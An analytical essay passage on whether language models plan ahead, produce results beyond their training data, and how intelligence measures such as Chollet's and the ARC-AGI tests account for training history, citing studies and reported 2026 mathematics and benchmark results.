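Pre-caching is when a model computes information at one position only because it will help predict later tokens. Myopic training removes the incentive to do this, but later positions can still use whatever was computed for earlier predictions. The resulting increase in loss therefore measures the benefit of pre-caching. With a small GPT-2 network, Wu and colleagues obtained a loss of 3.28 from ordinary training and 3.40 from myopic training. A network that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text was available without pre-caching.

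They also trained a network that read the ordinary network's stored activations but had to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary network's loss by only about 0.02.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. But these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so myopic training had to undo any pre-caching they had learned. Larger models may have had more to undo, which makes it hard to tell how they would have turned out if they had been trained myopically from the start.

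Rofin and colleagues trained tiny networks on children's stories and found an effect six times as large as the one in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to say why. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the ordinary network typically gave the correct token about twice the probability that the myopic one did. Grammar doesn't seem to account for the difference, because probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of network. Pre-caching did help the ordinary network represent how far into the story a passage came. The researchers conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, although they measured prediction loss, not the coherence of the stories.

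Large models are too expensive to retrain like this, so Rofin and colleagues took a finished one, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, and removed one feature at a time. They compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. Removing a feature for the word "An" affected almost nothing except the next-token prediction. Removing one for class and method definitions in computer code affected later tokens thousands of times more than the next one. Features at both extremes were unusually likely to concern code or the formal structure of text.

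They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the current activations. The map relied less on features with delayed effects than on features with immediate effects. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for most of the look-ahead in this model. However, the method could miss a plan that the model encodes in a more complex way or a plan for a more distant token.

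*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how much a network prepares for later tokens depends on the task. The activations of networks generating text from a formal grammar mostly contained information about the next few tokens, while those of networks finding long paths also contained a good deal about later steps, even when the networks were trained only to predict the next token. The failure on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle therefore doesn't extend to every task that requires a plan.

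### A rhyme and a line break

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for planning, because a poet who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may have no suitable word left. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a study of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line.

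The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending, so the model was not just replacing the last word when it reached the end of the line. This is much better evidence of planning than a probe that can predict later words.

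The study doesn't show how common such planning is. The researchers traced the network's calculations using a simplified copy, which gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of what the model computed. The result is compatible with the findings on Gemma 2, since most look-ahead in ordinary text could come from breadcrumbs while a model still plans its rhymes. Claude was also trained further after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show which stage taught it to plan.

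*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), another Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, examines how the model predicts line breaks, the example Alexander used in his argument about levels of optimisation. In text with lines of fixed width, the next token is a line break if the next word won't fit. The model receives only tokens, so it has to add up the lengths of those on the current line and infer the maximum width from earlier lines. It then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the word it would write next.

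The researchers found that the model represents the running count of characters along a curve in the space of activations, with nearby counts at nearby points. Some attention mechanisms rotate this curve so that it lines up with the representation of the line width when the end of the line is near. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. Changing the activations that encode the count changed the predicted line breaks. Inserting certain characters also disrupted the count by drawing the model's attention to the wrong place.

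The study covers one narrow skill, for which the researchers could list in advance the quantities the model would need. Nobody can make such a list for writing a novel or giving advice.

The models in these experiments are also small or old by the standards of 2026. Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both date from 2024, and the experiments that blocked parts of the training signal used even smaller networks. These experiments show that prediction training can lead a model to build a world model and prepare for later tokens, but not how much the largest current models do either.

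### What internals can settle

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that knowing a model's training task tells us little about how it performs the task. They reject the view that language models just count, on a huge scale, which words follow which. One of their reasons is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new ones right. The network's measured internal complexity often falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced a list of examples with a rule.

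Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding a model might have: grasping a concept, keeping track of the state of the world, and grasping a principle that connects many facts. For concepts, they discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only for this bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model answered a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method used to find such features is disputed, because it can also pick up statistical artefacts.

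They also claim that a model will never learn a distinction that doesn't improve next-token prediction. Rofin and colleagues' results support this only if the improvement can come at another position. Even when a disc's colour doesn't help predict the next move, the network may track it because it helps predict a later one or because the same weights are useful elsewhere.

Finding a world model doesn't show that the network always uses it. Beckmann and Queloz describe "parallel mechanisms" in language models, which they consider a major difference from human understanding. Several mechanisms can contribute to the same behaviour, so a shallow shortcut may operate alongside a general method. Nanda and colleagues found hints of this in OthelloGPT, which may use separate mechanisms to predict legal moves near the end of a game. Researchers would have to intervene while the model was producing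 a particular answer to find out which mechanism produced it.

Such experiments can refute the claim that a predictor contains only word statistics, but a sceptic who says that understanding also requires contact with the world outside the text can accept everything they found.

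## Whether the abilities go beyond the training data

OthelloGPT could predict legal moves for board positions that no legal game can reach, so a network trained on prediction can do more than repeat what it has seen.

Ada Lovelace raised the question in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that if she meant a machine can never do anything really new, then nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't simply grow from what they were taught. He also considered another reading, that a machine can never surprise us, and rejected it because machines frequently surprised him. He thought people believe machines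 can't surprise us because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in Science that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote it. Samuel replied in the same journal that the machine had no will, and that its apparent intentions were the programmer's or followed from them by rules the programmer had supplied. Both men accepted that the program followed Samuel's rules, including his rules for learning from experience, and came to play better than he did. They disagreed about whether the improvement was the machine's own, which no experiment can settle.

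Experiments can test other senses of "new". A model may produce wording that appears nowhere in its training data, combine skills that no training text combines, perform better than any of the people whose work it learned from, or find a result that nobody knew. It can do one of these things without the others. For example, a paraphrase of a famous proof is new only in its wording, and a game-playing program can beat the people it learned from using only moves they had made.

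### New wording

The simplest check is to search the training data for the runs of words that a model produces. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) did this for several models, using text held back from training as a baseline. For models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2 to 3% of the two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the baseline. For three-word runs, the figures were 17 to 22% and 31%. Most runs of five or more words were new, and for runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the baseline. In some cases, however, a model copied long passages whole, including some of over 1,000 words.

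Merrill and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found the opposite pattern in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. The models' text was less novel than human writing for runs longer than four tokens and more novel for shorter runs. Larger models copied more, as did models with less random sampling. The two studies used different models, data and sampling methods, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflict.

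New wording proves little about whether a model's abilities go beyond its training data. Randomly shuffled words would score higher for new wording than any good writer's prose, and the correct answer to a new sum might be a number that appears in thousands of documents. Lin thinks most model output recombines patterns from many sources, and that uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments, which a search for matching words would miss, are more common failings than verbatim copying.

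### New combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a theoretical reason to expect models to combine skills in new ways. They assume that each piece of text draws on several skills, picked at random from a long list, and that a model's avoidable loss comes from texts that require skills it can't apply together.

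Suppose each text needs five skills. Those five contain ten different sets of three. If a model failed on half of all possible sets of three, nearly every text would contain at least one set it failed on, and its loss would be high. A model with a low loss on new text must therefore handle most sets of three, including many that no training text used. Arora and Goyal also argue that a model about ten times larger should combine twice as many skills just as well.

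This argument depends largely on the assumption that skills are mixed at random in text. That assumption excludes rare skills like addition, which a model can lack while its average loss stays low. But in real text, some skills, such as legal reasoning and a formal tone, nearly always occur together, and others hardly ever do.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and Gupta, 2023) turned the idea into a test. An evaluator picks k skills at random from a list of N and asks a model for a short text that uses all of them. A prompt might ask for a few sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a self-serving excuse and some spatial reasoning. The number of combinations grows roughly as Nᵏ. With 100 skills, there are 4,950 pairs but about 75 million sets of five.

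Whether the training data contain a particular combination of skills also depends on how common each skill is. Suppose each skill appears in one short passage in 100, independently of the others, and the data contain 100 billion passages. A given set of three skills then appears in about 100,000 passages, and a given set of five in about ten. If only one passage in 1,000 is about sewing, the expected number of passages that are about sewing and use a given set of five skills is 0.01, so about 99% of such combinations would appear nowhere in the data.

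These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If each skill were four times as common, each combination would appear about ten times. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of calculation for GPT-4, which performed reasonably well with five skills, and conclude only that the result is "suggestive" of going beyond a stochastic parrot. Their caution is right, since outsiders can't search GPT-4's training data.

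Fine-tuning gives experimenters more control, because they know what they added. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on texts that combined one, two or three skills, then testing it on up to five. The model improved at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning texts. The pretraining data presumably included all of these skills, so the model learned from the fine-tuning examples how to combine them.

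### Which documents an answer depends on

Another approach is to trace an answer back to the training documents behind it. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They took five million pretraining documents and estimated how much each one had raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, which would take far too much computation, so they used a mathematical approximation called an influence function.

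One study compared 40 factual questions with 40 that needed simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of the line through two points. Each factual answer depended on its own set of training documents. For the smaller of the two models, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematical ones. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show a method, such as a formula for the slope or a program that calculates it. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers.

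We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from many demonstrations, and it counts against the idea that they look up their answers. However, five million documents are a small part of the pretraining data, so the rest could contain an influential copy of an answer. The questions were also easy, and people had already written out all the methods. A model that applies a known method to new numbers may produce a new answer without inventing anything.

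### Playing better than the players

A model trained to predict human chess moves can play better than the humans it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer only on transcripts of games. One version was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000. At a low temperature, where it nearly always chose its most probable move, it reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% of the points.

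The model can do this because the players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position each player finds the one good move 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned these proportions and samples from them will also find the good move 40% of the time. If it always picks the most probable move, it will find the good one every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling can make a model outperform every one of its sources, but it doesn't always do so. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, a model that picks the most probable move falls into it every time and does worse than the players as a group. A version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers suspect that those games were less varied, so there was less for the model to average out.

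The result is strong evidence that a predictor can outperform the people it predicts, since this network wasn't rewarded for winning and had no program to search ahead for it. But averaging can't recover a good move that hardly any player would choose. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, found such a move against the champion Lee Sedol, one that a professional would have been very unlikely to play. AlphaGo isn't a language model. It had improved by playing against itself, and it searched ahead before choosing a move.

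Language models can take part in a similar kind of search if another program can score their suggestions. Lin gives the example of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly proposes changes to programs and an evaluator keeps the better ones. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution for most and improved on it for several.

### Results that nobody knew

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but someone has to check that the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, had marked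 these problems "open" because he personally didn't know of a solution.

The following year, the research organisation Epoch AI built a more careful test with Bloom's help. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on his site for their difficulty and importance. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It can consult a stored collection of papers but not the internet, and it gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

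OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, and it solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, so that success wasn't a lucky guess, but it had failed two to five times on most of the problems it never solved.

This is good evidence that a system can find results that weren't in its training data. Nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the latest published cutoff for any tested model's training data was June. The low score may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier that year, its argument took 18 pages in English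 and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

OpenAI's own claims are much larger. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 results, from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claims that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and that another 27% solve special cases. By 29 October, Epoch counted 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts.

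Outsiders have checked only part of this. About 42% of the main results come with a complete Lean proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries about the majority without Lean proofs and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

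Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for its Lean proofs. A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution.

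The year's most famous claim has the same gap. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and found every step valid. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared a few days later, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the statement proved in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand.

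### New results from old ideas

Some of these discoveries combine published ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from Astra, one of which answered a long-standing question about groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Another of the ten, about packing balls in spaces with a thousand or more dimensions, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would update its paper.

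A result can therefore be new even when all its main ideas were already published, as long as nobody had combined them. Human mathematicians also build on earlier papers. But if the hard idea was already in someone else's paper, the proof is weaker evidence that the system can invent such ideas. Judging how inventive a proof is requires reading it closely, and few people have yet read most of these proofs.

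It is uncertain whether people chose the problems in October's release, though Lovelace might have replied that they did. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or contrary to what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae.

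These discoveries don't show what next-token prediction can achieve by itself, because the recent systems behind them have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that when an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, one of its developers credited advances in reinforcement learning and in using more computation when answering. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mainly brings out ones that pretraining had already produced. In Epoch's test, the system could also keep revising its proof until the checker accepted it. The chess network is much better evidence about prediction, though it achieved far less.

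### Abilities that surprise their developers

People sometimes cite "emergent abilities" as evidence that language models have gone beyond their training. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), define these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

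Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and its mistakes are independent. An all-or-nothing score gives credit only when all ten digits are right:

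| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If larger models move steadily down the left-hand column, the all-or-nothing score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's sums by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the improvement became smooth. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred with two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher score.

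This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one serious bug may be useless, so users may well experience a sudden change. It also doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even on smoother metrics.

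Surprise is separate from the four kinds of novelty because it depends on what the developers had measured and expected. Training text contains many worked sums, so a model that suddenly learns to add may surprise its developers without going beyond the skills in its data. Conversely, the chess network became better than the players whose games it was trained on, through a process that a short calculation can predict.

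## Measures of intelligence that take training into account

The network in the chess experiment became stronger than the players it learned from. If a person reached the same rating after a few dozen games, many people would think her more intelligent than the network, because she needed much less practice. If intelligence is a rate of learning, we can't judge it from final skill alone; we also need to know how much training it took to reach that skill. Training history then matters, though for a different reason than in debunking arguments.

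### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, turned this idea into a formal definition. He equates intelligence with skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are hard to generalise to. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store a good response to every situation it meets and, in a new situation, reuse the response to the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would be helpless in a situation unlike those it had stored.

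His real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

For each task, Chollet's measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and he averages this over the tasks we care about, giving more weight to the valuable ones. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution differs from the simplest method that works on the practice examples.

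He defines all three using the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If someone who already has the untrained system needs only 900 more bits to reconstruct that program, the system's priors are 0.1. If they still need 500 bits when they also have the simplest method that fits the practice examples, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5.

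Suppose two systems each solve 90% of the puzzles in a test. System A has never encountered puzzles of this kind and learns from the examples in the test. System B had already trained on a million similar puzzles.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Experience during the test | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Result | 0.45 | 0.045 |

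System A's result is ten times B's for the same score, because B had little left to work out. Slow learning also lowers the result. If A had to receive the same information five times before absorbing it, its experience would be 4.5 and its result about 0.1. These figures are invented, and nobody can calculate exact ones for real systems, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job.

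The formula doesn't include the training objective. On this measure, there is good reason to think less of a model's performance if it was trained on a million similar puzzles, but not merely because it was trained to predict the next token.

Under this definition, a system that could already do every task would get almost no credit, since it would have nothing left to learn. Chollet accepts this odd consequence. One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. He also agrees that performance is the right measure when we only want the task done, as when someone is choosing a program to translate contracts.

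### New to the system, or new to its developers

A task can be new to a system even though its developers know it well. Chollet uses "system-centric generalisation" for the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, and "developer-aware generalisation" for the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers.

In the 1960s, for example, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. It could solve a puzzle it had never received before, but Evans knew this type of puzzle and had written the method into the program. Chollet says that in such cases the developers are solving the test, and that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

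Developers can also pass their knowledge to a model through training data. If they know that a test consists of puzzles about rotating shapes, they can generate thousands of such puzzles for the model to practise on. The test questions will still be new to the model, so checking the training data for copies of them won't reveal the advantage.

### Judging by performance alone

Turing's 1950 paper proposed a different approach, in which a judge decides whether a machine can pass as human in a typed conversation. The judge does not consider how the machine learned to converse. Chollet objects that this leaves the definition of intelligence to unreliable judges, and thinks Turing meant the test mainly as a device in a philosophical argument.

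In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues also judge intelligence by performance. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that current AI has it by reasonable standards. We judge other people by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. In response to the objection that language models need far more data than children do, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took one.

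That is true of their chess. But if both masters took up an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the one who mastered chess in only a year to learn the new game faster, and Chollet's definition is meant to capture this difference. The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about what a system can do now and the other about how well it would learn something else.

In his reply on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more general point in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous blog post about the article. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but it wouldn't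 be if you knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Maudlin argues that the origin of behaviour is relevant evidence in the same way, and that taking it into account isn't a bias against machines.

Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things. A chess program can play well without any of those abilities.

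This is a good argument for discounting a machine's score on a task it may have practised heavily, but a weaker one for ignoring performance altogether. Maudlin would not call a system intelligent on the basis of its output alone, however good, because a large enough look-up table could produce the same output. This shows that intelligence isn't the same as good output. But a table would fail on any question its makers hadn't anticipated, so success on such questions is still good evidence of intelligence.

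### The charge of moving standards

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good draughts, critics said "that's not thinking". If people raise the standard every time a machine meets it, no machine can count as intelligent.

Chollet answers that the critics were often right, because the earlier standard was based on a mistake. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used little more than fast search. Because its designers had found this shortcut, playing chess well was no longer evidence of the other abilities. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the researchers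 who designed the program.

A test can lose its value when developers build or train systems to pass it. But a sceptic could use this point to dismiss any result after the fact. It is fairer to publish a test in advance, make it hard to train for, and say what success would mean. Chollet tried to do this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

### The ARC tests

An ARC task gives the solver pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. Other tasks involve completing a symmetrical pattern or finding the shape that appears most often.

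Chollet designed the tasks to exclude several unfair advantages. They use no words, arrows or pictures of real things, so knowledge from books should help little. They require only ideas that he thinks people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. People wrote most of the tasks, because developers could have worked out how a program generated them and produced unlimited practice material. He also kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks private. But he acknowledged that the tasks might overlap in ways that allowed shortcuts, and that nobody had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else.

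In 2019, Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to make progress on ARC. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, has since released two harder versions. The first, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same kind of grid puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring over 90%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, originally the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that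 level. A very low score can therefore mean either that a model wins slowly or that it never wins.

The best score at the release was 0.37%, which became 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its results in April. The scores then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model and set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release, after revision | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% |
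| July | Claude Opus 5, standard harness | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's context management | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. Sol's result also depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain from similar features.

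Chollet judges a harness by whether it contains help with the particular test. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had built for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The developers had supplied the understanding of the familiar game. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers general features fair if every customer can use them. Astra's 99.9% is therefore a legitimate result, but 62.7% is the better figure for comparison with other models. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both scores on 28 October.

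### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. Astra also kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were and which steps to take next.

This result is stronger evidence than the score alone, because ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that people would remain more efficient even when AI could win the games. ARC Prize, which is already planning its next test, now calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

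This looks like the behaviour McCorduck complained about, but ARC Prize said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition of AGI also gives the successive tests the common purpose of finding things that people still learn more efficiently than machines. McCorduck's complaint would be fairer if ARC Prize gave Astra no credit for passing.

Targeted training is a more serious difficulty. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before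 making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on that genre of game, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

The same uncertainty applies to Astra, which came out even later. The private games used to test it may have been new to both OpenAI and the model, but the type of game was not. In Chollet's formula, practice on that type would raise the model's priors and lower the generalisation difficulty, so its 99.9% result could reflect either very efficient learning or extensive preparation. Testing the same model on a type of task that its developers could not have anticipated would be one way to distinguish the two.

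### Counting evolution and school

People have training histories too. Chollet treats the knowledge they inherit through evolution as priors, and tries to make comparisons fair by using tasks that require little other knowledge. He expects this inborn knowledge to be limited, because natural selection passes on information slowly and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. He admits that psychologists haven't settled exactly what it includes.

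His formula counts only the relevant knowledge that a newborn has, however many generations it took to evolve. If we treat pretraining like evolution, we should likewise count only the relevant knowledge in the finished model, an amount that can never exceed 1.0 in his units. If we treat pretraining as experience, the amount has no such limit, because the formula counts relevant information again each time a slow learner fails to absorb it. If this came to 50, the denominator would be about 50 times as large for the same model with the same score. Alexander's comparison between pretraining and a brain's learning would favour the second treatment, but the formula doesn't specify which to use.

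The difference matters because people learn from so little text. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, estimates that a person is exposed to about 200 million tokens of language, and notes that deaf people who rely on signing and reading manage with far less. A commenter under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that other data from sight and hearing doesn't explain this. By his rough estimate, which he hadn't checked, vision makes up over 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are just as capable except where sight is directly relevant. Even so, dividing a model's token count by a person's doesn't give Chollet's measure, because most of the text a model reads is irrelevant to any particular task.

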